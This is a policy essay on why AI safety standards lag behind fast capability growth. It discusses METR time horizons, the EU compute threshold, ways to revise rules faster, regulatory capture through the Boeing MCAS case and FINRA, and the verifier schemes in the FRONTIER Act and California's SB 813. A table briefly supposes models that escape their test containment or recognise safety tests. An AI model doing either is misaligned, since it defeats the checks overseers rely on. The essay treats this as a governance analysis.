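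In Europe, CEN says it adopts most of its standards within three years, but standards with legal effect take longer. CEN and CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity* gives an average of 6.1 years for harmonised standards. The Commission spends 1.7 years on the request, the standards bodies spend 3.1 to 4.4 years on the draft, and submission and publication take 1.2 years. The two bodies published these figures to rebut a claim that the process takes eight years, but conceded in *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market* (2026) that it is still too slow. Legislation also takes time. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

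### How fast the models change

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long human experts take to do a task. A model has a 50% time horizon of two hours if it is likely to succeed half the time at software tasks that take an expert two hours. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recently it has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

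If a standard takes three years to write and the horizon doubles every four months, the horizon will double nine times in that period, growing by a factor of 512 (2^9). If it doubles every seven months, it will double about 5.1 times, growing by a factor of about 35.

Other measures have grown more slowly. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested models that had to answer without first writing out their reasoning, and found that their time horizon doubled about once a year. The table shows how many times longer a horizon would become at each of these rates.

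| Time to write the standard | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 months (OSHA's fastest) | 13 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 36 months (typical European drafting) | 512 | 35 | 8 |
| 93 months (OSHA's average) | About 10 million | About 10,000 | About 215 |

METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. A 35-fold increase would take that to 420 hours, or about ten working weeks, and a 512-fold increase would take it to about three working years. The figure of 10 million is not a reliable forecast, since a trend of a few years can't support an extrapolation that long.

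Even the current level of AI capability is uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's range for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks in the set. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, equal to about 15 months of growth if the time horizon doubles every four months.

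Critics also doubt that the measure is a good guide to ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic, partly because all of them can be scored automatically and none involves dealing with other people or programs. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that succeeding half the time is a low bar. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data from inside OpenAI and Google suggesting that the tasks AI systems can handle in real research are much shorter than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. METR's own update of November 2026 gives the critics some support. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful.

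The pace could also change. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies have less room to expand reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewarded attempts. But according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated after 11 weeks inside Anthropic that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. A regulator can't safely assume that the pace will hold or that it will slow.

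Benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that researchers use to compare models, show the speed of AI progress more directly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, a model scored 97.6% on a corrected version. Epoch AI, which maintains the benchmark, corrected it in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

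FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, but a safety test could also become outdated quickly and contain errors. If a law had used the original Tier 4 problems to distinguish strong models from weak ones, they would have stopped working for that purpose within 14 months, one month less than OSHA took to write its fastest standard. Some of the problems would also have been faulty. Writing a test quickly doesn't help much if there is no time to find its mistakes.

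### Which parts go out of date

How quickly a standard becomes outdated depends mostly on how closely its wording follows what current models can do, so a 512-fold increase in the time horizon does not make a rule 512 times more outdated. For example, a company's duty to protect its models from theft matters at least as much when the models can do years of work as when they can do hours of it.

| Part of a standard | Example | What makes it out of date | Speed |
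|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to assess risks | Examine whether a model could help with a cyberattack | A kind of harm that nobody listed | Slow |
| Duty to report | Tell the regulator about serious incidents | A new kind of incident outside the definition | Slow |
| Duty to contain | Keep a model inside its test environment | Very little | Slow |
| Containment design | Use a named type of closed environment | A model that finds a way out | Fast |
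| Test protocol | Give the model a fixed set of hacking tasks | Models that solve every task or recognise the test | Fast |
| Pass mark | Refuse 99 of 100 harmful requests | New ways of wording the requests | Fast |
| Compute threshold | Apply extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | More efficient training and more computation at the time of use | Fast |

Most of the EU's requirements for the most capable models are likely to go out of date slowly. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers involved, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and none of them is likely to stop mattering because a better model comes out.

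Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, has defended the AI Act's ability to keep up with AI capabilities. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), she argues that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle and that the Commission can draw on a panel of 60 scientific experts. By October 2026 her staff were reviewing answers from more than 30 companies to questions about their safety and security measures.

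That is a reasonable defence of the duties, but they last because they leave the details open. Each of the 30 companies can answer in its own terms, and the Commission still needs a current test to judge the answers. Reporting deadlines can also become outdated. Fifteen days may be soon enough to report a flaw that one person exploited, but far too late for an attack by hundreds of agents that ends in a few days.

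### The training-compute threshold

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP shows that even a simple number goes out of date. Legislators chose it in 2023 because models trained with more computation were generally more capable, and because a developer can calculate the total before training ends.

Since then, researchers have found ways to get the same capability from less computation. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example near the slow end of that range, in which a model that needed 10,000 advanced chips to train in 2022 needed only about 1,000 two years later.

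Suppose a dangerous ability took 10^25 FLOP to produce in 2023. If the compute required fell by a factor of three each year, it would be about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP by 2026, and a developer could produce the same ability while staying well below the threshold. If it fell by a factor of 60 each year, it would be even lower than that after one year.

This is an argument for lowering the threshold, but most of the political pressure in Europe has been to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms. Bertuzzi (2026) adds in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the existing threshold within months.

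Those who want to raise the compute threshold and those who want to lower it disagree about its purpose. A threshold meant to cover only the few most advanced models has to rise as those models grow, while one meant to cover every model that could cause a certain kind of harm has to fall as training becomes more efficient. The Commission's guidelines, in a copy hosted by PPC Land (2025), describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold. But a model that could help someone make a virus in 2026 will be just as dangerous in 2028, when it is no longer among the most advanced.

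A model can often do better if it uses more computation when answering, either by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts and picking the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that the EU threshold and the American one that President Trump revoked both ignore this computation. Ansari gives the illustration of an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers straight away, but might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length. Developers can also copy abilities from a larger model into a smaller one, or adapt an existing model. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), adapting a model typically takes less than 1% of the computation used to train it originally.

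*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests measuring training and inference compute together, as a weighted sum of their logarithms. If inference has half the weight of training, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP that uses 10^14 FLOP on an answer scores 26 + 7 = 33, and a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10^18 FLOP on an answer scores 24 + 9 = 33. The EU threshold covers only the first model, though the two might be about equally capable.

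The combined measure is harder to put into law because it depends on how long customers decide to have a model work on a problem, which its developer can't know at the end of training. Cloud companies could monitor heavy use instead, and Ansari finds that commercial versions of much of the necessary technology already exist. He also finds that none of it would be adequate against a powerful state running its own models, and notes that monitoring what people ask a model intrudes on privacy much more than monitoring training runs.

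A threshold can still work as an easy-to-apply first filter, and Ansari would keep it for that purpose. But regular updates may not keep it workable indefinitely. *The Closing Window* warns that if training a catastrophically dangerous model eventually takes only a single consumer graphics chip, regulating computation will probably become infeasible. A threshold that low would cover anyone with a good gaming computer.

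### Ways to revise a rule faster

The Commission can already change the EU's threshold without a new law. Article 51 of the AI Act, reproduced at ai-act-law.eu, requires it to amend the figure by delegated act when necessary to reflect better algorithms and hardware. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend to six.

So far the delay has come from the Commission, not the procedure. A review of the threshold was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but by April it had not committed to a change. Delegated power also gives officials more discretion, so EU law allows it only for non-essential parts of legislation. Companies that planned around one figure can find that it has changed. In the United States, agencies that stretch such a power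 have faced more risk in court since 2024, when judges stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

A legislature could instead write the change into the law, for example by dividing the threshold by three every year. That would remove the discretion but fix in law a guess about how fast training efficiency improves. After two years the threshold would be nine times lower, but if efficiency had improved 60-fold each year, it should have been 3,600 times lower.

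**Interim rules** take effect at once, while the agency collects comments for a final version. The US Commerce Department used one in October 2022 to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia soon offered a chip with slower data transfer that fell just outside the limits, and the department tightened the limits a year later. The department can act much faster than OSHA, partly because export rules are exempt from the usual duty to consult the public first. However, companies have less chance to point out mistakes, and a later administration can drop such a rule quickly. In May 2025 the department said it would not enforce a broader chip rule that it had issued that January under President Biden.

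**Sunset dates** make a rule expire unless the legislature renews it. This keeps outdated rules from surviving through neglect, but a useful rule can also lapse that way, as the antitrust exemption for sharing cyber threat information did in 2025. A required review avoids that risk by leaving the old standard in force in the meantime. The Clean Air Act, for example, tells the Environmental Protection Agency to review its standards for hazardous air pollutants at least every eight years. Eight years would be too long for AI tests, and GAO found that even on that schedule the agency has struggled to meet its duties under that part of the Act, partly for lack of money.

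**Outcome duties** require a firm to avoid a harm without specifying how. Under US law, employers must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury, even if OSHA has no standard on the hazard. OSHA had no standard for crowds, but it used this duty against Walmart after about 2,000 shoppers surged into a store in 2008 and trampled a worker to death. However, OSHA has to show that the industry recognised the hazard, and officials told GAO that they often can't do this when a hazard is just emerging. An AI developer could likewise argue that a hazard was unrecognised the first time a model did something nobody had seen before. Firms also can't be sure in advance what will satisfy a court.

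**Safety cases** are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. An AI developer might use test results to argue that its model can't carry out a serious cyberattack. Once models become capable enough to do so, the developer has to make a different argument, perhaps that its safeguards would stop an attack, but the rule requiring a safety case doesn't need to change.

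The quality of a safety case depends on the people who write and examine it. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that its long service record meant it was safe. A developer who wants to release an AI model has an even stronger reason to assume it is safe, even though AI has no such record.

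**Pre-approved change plans** come from medical device regulation. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration approve a plan for future changes along with the device. For example, a company that sells software for detecting signs of stroke in brain scans might plan to retrain it on new scans each year, and release the new version only if it still finds at least 90% of strokes in a set test. Once the plan is approved, the company can make those updates without a new application.

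The plan has to describe the changes in advance, and the device must keep its intended purpose. Such a plan could suit routine changes to an AI model's filters or monitoring. It would be much less suitable for a new frontier model, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. A regulator that approved a broad enough plan would in effect be letting the company decide. The FAA's special conditions for novel aircraft have the opposite weakness, because the regulator has to study each aircraft afresh.

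Emergency orders are the fastest tool. The Commission can now restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), and it can do so case by case, without first revising a general standard. However, companies may not know what will trigger an order, which was the problem with the American action against Fable.

Emergency rules for a whole industry have fared badly in court. OSHA issued nine between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked or struck down all or part of five. In 1983 it estimated that a six-month emergency limit on asbestos would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths. A court found the estimate too uncertain and thought it should face public scrutiny first. In November 2021, OSHA issued another emergency rule, which made large employers require Covid-19 vaccination or testing. The Supreme Court blocked it within ten weeks.

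The US mine safety regulator has done better than OSHA. GAO found that it had issued five emergency standards since 1987 and nobody had challenged them in court. It regulates a single industry, and courts review its rules less strictly. Its inspectors also visit every mine at least twice a year, so it already has much of the evidence it needs when something goes wrong. An AI regulator with inspectors inside the laboratories would be in a similar position, but if it began collecting evidence only after an emergency, its position would be closer to OSHA's.

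Most of these tools keep the duty in law but put the test for meeting it somewhere easier to change. A legislature could also leave testing to state-licensed verifiers, who would revise their own methods. In each case, someone outside the legislature gains power over what the duty means in practice.

### Are private agreements faster?

A single organisation can change a test faster than a regulator can change a rule. An AI company can replace its internal tests within weeks. METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, adding longer ones and removing some flawed ones, and published another expanded version that November. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

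Industry can weaken its own standards within weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI both loosened their safety promises by rewriting their own policies. A regulator would normally have to publish a proposal and answer objections before making such a change. Some of the delay that critics complain about therefore protects standards from companies that want easier ones.

Anthropic has also set a threshold for its own research, and the outcome shows both the speed and the weakness of private standards. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI compressed two years of progress into one. In August 2026 it said it did not believe it had reached the threshold. It then let METR investigate, and by early November METR had estimated that progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi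 reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold.

No agency in the rulemaking studies could have written a threshold and checked it that quickly. But Anthropic chose the threshold, was the first to judge whether it had reached it, and then removed much of METR's evidence from the public report. Outsiders learned about the problem quickly but couldn't check the conclusion themselves.

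An agreement among rivals takes longer than a decision by one company. The Frontier Model Forum existed for more than a year before it announced an agreement to share information, even though information sharing is one of the easiest things to agree on. The companies planning SAFA have not yet announced its launch.

European figures suggest that much of the delay comes from reaching agreement. CEN and CENELEC take 2.6 to 2.7 years to draft a standard with no legal role, compared with 3.1 to 4.4 years for a harmonised one. Government involvement adds considerable time, especially when the Commission's work before and after drafting is included. Even without it, a committee of experts takes more than two and a half years, long enough for the time horizon to double nearly eight times at the recent rate.

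Three companies could agree on standards faster than a committee open to everyone, partly because they would leave out smaller firms and public comment. But courts have been most tolerant of private standards that outsiders had a fair chance to influence.

Regulation can also come before private action. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, observes that Europe put much of what Amodei asked for into law in August 2025, more than a year before his essay. Europe did this through broad duties, and is still waiting for the detailed standards meant to support its rules on high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that those rules now take effect on fixed dates whether or not the standards are ready.

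### Would slowing development help?

Standards can keep pace more easily if the regulator writes them faster or companies develop models more slowly. If the time horizon doubled every eight months instead of every four, it would double 4.5 times during a three-year rulemaking and grow about 23-fold instead of 512-fold. Cutting the rulemaking to 18 months would have the same effect with the horizon still doubling every four months. A standard that slowed development could therefore make later standards easier to write.

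A delay before release wouldn't necessarily slow the rate of progress. Suppose every model has to spend two months in testing before it goes on sale, while its developer works on the next one. The models on sale would always be two months behind where they would otherwise be, so their time horizon would be about 30% shorter, but it would still double every four months. Progress on the developer's internal models might not slow at all, and METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic depended on models the public had never seen.

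A rule would have to limit development itself to change the doubling time, as Amodei's proposed speed limits on recursive self-improvement attempt to do. A cap on training computation is easier to check, but efficiency gains would continue to make models under the cap more capable. The cap would have a larger effect if it also slowed efficiency research, which requires computation for experiments. Nobody has tried such a cap, so the size of that effect is a guess.

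The first rule to slow AI development would have to be written while development was still moving at its existing pace. This favours a crude limit with a review date, which a legislature could pass quickly, over a detailed standard that needs three years of committee work. A crude limit would stop some harmless research and miss some dangerous research. Like any national rule, it would also leave developers in other countries free to continue the restricted research.

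Extra time is useful only if people use it to improve the standards. OSHA worked on its silica dust standard for 19 years, even though the chemistry of silica was not changing. A legislature that limited the pace of AI development would also have to pay for enough engineers and testers to write better standards before the limit expired.

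## Who knows enough to write the standards, and can they be kept independent of the largest firms?

The largest developers employ most of the specialists on frontier models, and they hold the models, training records and internal test results. Without their help, a regulator may write a test that misses a real danger or blocks a harmless model, but if it depends on them, it may end up serving their interests, which economists call regulatory capture. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, adds that some of the necessary knowledge is unwritten and known only to insiders, so a regulator can't get it just by demanding documents.

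### What public bodies have now

Britain's AI Security Institute has unusually strong technical expertise for a public body. In 2025 it had an annual budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, and by the end of that year it had tested over 30 models, some before release. But it has access to models only because developers agree to provide it, and it can't make them fix anything.

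The EU's AI Office has the legal power that the British institute lacks, but less capacity to test models. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, many of whom worked on other things, such as research funding and industrial policy. It has budgeted about €9 million for outside contractors to help test for dangers such as cyberattacks.

CAISI, the American centre, has little money and no legal power over developers. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024. Under President Trump's June order, developers may choose to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners get it, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

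A bipartisan draft bill in June 2026 would have given CAISI a basis in statute and authorised $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It would also have let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale, which stopped at $195,200 in 2025. The bill that followed in July, the FRONTIER Act, drops these provisions and gives the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions creates the post, with no funding or hiring authority and very limited power to charge fees. It also notes that Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, recently left CAISI.

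A company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier has spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. That is about $3.3 billion a year, nearly 40 times the British institute's budget. An inspector can spend less than the company it inspects, but it needs enough people to notice when the company's account is wrong.

Representative Josh Gottheimer thinks outside testing firms can't replace government reviewers because they lack capacity and security clearances. His bill, introduced on 10 November, would make developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deploying a model. But if the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so a shortage of reviewers would benefit developers.

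### How delegation failed at Boeing

One response to a shortage of public experts is to let manufacturers' employees check designs on the regulator's behalf, as the FAA does. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees did this work, overseen by an FAA office of just over 40 people. The 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017, shows how this arrangement can fail.

The aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. The first version acted only if sensors detected both a steep angle and a high force, and it could move that part of the tail by no more than 0.6 degrees.

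In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. It dropped the force condition and let MCAS move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, so a single faulty angle sensor could set off the software repeatedly. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA's test pilots knew about the change, but its key certification engineers and the officials deciding on pilot training did not. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing.

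Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. A House committee found that several Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about this and didn't tell the agency. Boeing also asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the official who agreed didn't know that MCAS had been made more powerful.

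In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA then estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 a second crash, in Ethiopia, killed 157 people.

Boeing's engineers had the knowledge the FAA needed, but it didn't reach the right officials, partly because the engineers worked for a company that wanted to certify the aircraft quickly and avoid costly pilot training.

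Congress reformed the system in 2020 without ending it. The FAA must now approve the employees who act for it and assign its own advisers to them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including information about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA can't delegate work on a critical design feature until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Managers who interfere with the designated employees can be fined. In 2024 an expert panel created by the law found that Boeing had reduced, but not eliminated, its managers' opportunities to retaliate against these employees.

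AI developers could easily repeat the MCAS mistake, since they often change a model after testing it. An evaluator who approved a model in March may know nothing about the version on sale in June, unless the developer has to report the change and someone outside the company can tell whether it matters.

### How a standard can keep newcomers out

If complying with a standard cost $20 million a year regardless of firm size, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. The large company might therefore welcome a stricter standard, even one that did little for safety.

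Legislators usually reply by exempting small firms. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must report serious incidents and publish information about each new model it deploys. A developer that also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must have a published safety framework and an annual audit. A developer above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also hire a licensed verifier. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the top tier at roughly five companies. Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, says in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that this approach lets smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red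 tape.

This is a good answer to the objection about cost, and Thomas adds that compliance is cheap compared with the billions that a frontier model already costs. But a developer leaves the bill's lowest tier only if both its revenue and its spending are high. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion and sold almost nothing would stay in that tier, with no framework, audit or verifier. It could be a promising newcomer or a company that keeps its best system in-house to build the next one. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, although more efficient training will probably let developers build dangerous models below them.

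A size threshold also doesn't prevent a standard's content from favoring incumbents. For example, a rule might require developers to monitor how people use their models. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do this, but *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) notes that it is often infeasible for a company that lets anyone download its model. The rule would in effect ban open models once their developers passed the size threshold. That might be the right decision for a dangerous model, but a committee of companies that sell closed models shouldn't make it.

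### A standards organisation with outsiders on its committees

Hovenkamp, an antitrust scholar, thinks legislation is too political and too slow, and proposes a standard-setting organisation instead. About 600 such private bodies operate in the United States, and governments take part in some of them. He also cites these bodies as evidence against Khan's argument that enforcers can rely on existing law. If lawsuits after the harm were enough, he argues, it is hard to see why so many industries write standards in advance.

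In an AI version, the developers' engineers would draft standards with independent experts and public officials. Members would normally fund the organisation through fees, and could agree not to deploy any product it had identified as unsafe. The organisation could discipline its members but would have no power over anyone else unless a government granted it. If a laboratory that tested models for the organisation did careless work, the organisation or an accreditation body could stop recognising the laboratory's results.

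A formal seat for the public may not change much. The developers would send full-time specialists to every meeting, while a consumer group might send one person who also had to follow a dozen other committees. A company can sometimes fill a meeting with its own voters, as happened in the steel conduit case. The usual remedies are published drafts, a right of appeal and limits on how many votes one industry can hold. Public money for the outsiders' travel and technical advice would probably help more than another chance to comment, since only three organisations commented on the nuclear rule.

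This design needs a great deal of coordination among competitors, because their engineers write the standard together. Antitrust law allows this if the procedure is fair. But a developer that doesn't like the result can leave, so in the harsher version of the race a member would still gain by cutting corners. The organisation could write a good standard, but a regulator would have to make it binding.

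### A self-regulatory organisation

Thomas, a law student, would make membership compulsory. His model is FINRA, the brokers' regulator, which has more than 3,000 member firms. Their fees fund its budget of about $1.3 billion, so it can pay market salaries. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel members, who can appeal to its federal supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

In his version for AI, Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every developer above certain limits to join one body, built from the Frontier Model Forum. Each member would have a seat on its board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. Staff from the laboratories would work on its technical committees. If a model scored above a set level on a test for biological danger, for instance, its developer would have to run further tests before release. A developer that skipped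 them could face a fine or have the model suspended.

The design can also speed up rulemaking. At FINRA, a minor rule change takes effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. A larger change needs approval in advance, which often takes a few months. An AI body could use the faster track to replace a test that models had learned to pass. Its members could also use that track to make a test easier, and the change would stand unless their supervisor reversed it within 60 days.

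Financial history gives some reason to worry about independence. Nasdaq share prices used to move in eighths of a dollar, and in 1994 two economists found that dealers in many leading shares almost never quoted odd eighths. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents, so an investor who bought and sold 1,000 shares could lose an extra $125. The dealers were members of FINRA's predecessor, which was supposed to police them. The SEC later required it to put more outsiders on its governing board.

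An AI body might have only a dozen members, each far more powerful than a typical stockbroker. Thomas replies that a supervisor can watch a dozen companies more closely than 3,000. That depends on the supervisor having enough experts of its own, and a dozen firms can also collude more easily than 3,000. Thomas also argues, persuasively, that the companies already influence policy through private lobbying, which this system would partly replace with a public process.

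If FINRA does its job badly, the SEC can overrule or sanction it, but there is no rival body to take over. The SEC may also have to review a serious penalty before it takes effect. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, reasoning that a private body probably can't exercise that much power alone. An AI standards body might likewise have to wait for government review before shutting down a developer.

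This design would involve more coordination among competitors than any of the others discussed here. They would sit on the board, supply staff and help write rules for one another, which could include a minimum testing time before release. Congress would make this lawful by putting the system in statute. SAFA, as planned, would have much of this structure without the statute.

### Licensed verifiers in the federal bill

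The FRONTIER Act would instead put private inspectors between the government and the developers. The Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and license independent verification organisations. Applicants would have to explain their tests, how they would keep them up to date, and how they would stay independent of the AI industry. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law.

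Each of the largest developers would have to hire one of these verifiers and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The process would then work like this:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer can't get it softened first.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier what it has done or will do about any recommended corrections.
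3. Within another seven days, the verifier says whether those steps are adequate.
4. If new information or a changed model makes an earlier finding invalid, the verifier must send a further report within seven days of reaching that conclusion.
5. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The fourth step addresses what went wrong with MCAS, at least if the verifier learns about the change. The verifier's staff would also work for a separate organisation, unlike Boeing's designated employees.

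After a referral, the Secretary could restrict or suspend the development, sale or internal use of a model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. The penalty for defying an order could reach $10 million per violation per day.

The government has fewer tools before a risk is imminent. The bill fines a developer up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire a verifier, denying it access or ignoring the verifier's report. It doesn't directly fine a developer that responds to the report but rejects the advice, although the Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections compulsory. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the verifier model, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close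 gaps early.

The standard that verifiers apply is also very loose. A developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $5 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A verifier who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in 1,000 gets an expected loss of $1 billion and approves, while one who puts it at one in 100 gets $10 billion and objects. There are no accident records to show which estimate is right.

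Since the developer chooses its verifier, it has a reason to look for a lenient one. The small market would make this worse. It has only about five customers, so if three verifiers shared them as evenly as possible, a verifier that lost one client would lose at least half its work. A verifier's leniency might also go unnoticed for a long time. If it accepted a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, there would still be about a 90% chance of no catastrophe in ten years.

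Fathom answers that the government can revoke a bad verifier's licence. The bill requires revocation if models that the verifier approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer ignored good advice. Obsolete methods and lost independence are also grounds for revocation. The Under Secretary could order a second assessment to check the first, and Congress's auditors would report each year on whether verifiers were independent. These powers are useful, but somebody in the Under Secretary's office would have to recognise a lenient assessment before anything went wrong, and the bill provides no money to hire such a person.

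The bill protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except when their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations would risk inspecting a product that could cause a trillion dollars of damage. But with this immunity, careless verifiers would have little to fear except losing their licence.

An experiment in India suggests a better defence against shopping for lenient verifiers. Industrial plants in Gujarat had to hire their own pollution auditors, who often reported false readings just below the legal limit. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues worked with the state regulator to assign auditors to some plants at random, pay them a fixed fee from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't, and the plants cut their pollution.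 A pollution reading is much easier to recheck than a judgement about catastrophic risk. But assigning AI verifiers at random and paying them centrally, instead of letting developers choose them as the FRONTIER Act does, would remove their reason to please the developer.

This design needs little direct coordination among rivals because each developer deals with its own verifier and with the government. But each developer has to explain in its framework how it incorporates "widely-accepted" industry practices, and someone has to develop those practices, so joint research and bodies like the Frontier Model Forum would still have a role.

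The bill had made little visible progress by late November 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. As introduced, the bill would stop states from placing new requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would keep stronger state laws, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported a week later that no bill text had followed. Lieu, a member of the incoming Democratic leadership, was drafting a rival bill on testing and audits.

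If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to start again in a House where Democrats will have at least 259 seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the dispute over state law was still going on in December. That dispute also affects the risk of capture, because if states can keep stronger rules, a developer that wins over the federal office still has to comply with California's.

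### California's voluntary version

California passed its own verifier law first, when the governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for designating verifiers and the procedures for suspending them. Developers do not have to hire a verifier, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

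A verifier may accept payment from the company it assesses, but the amount can't depend on the result. The agency can consider suspending a verifier for conflicts of interest, misleading statements or poor security. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency.

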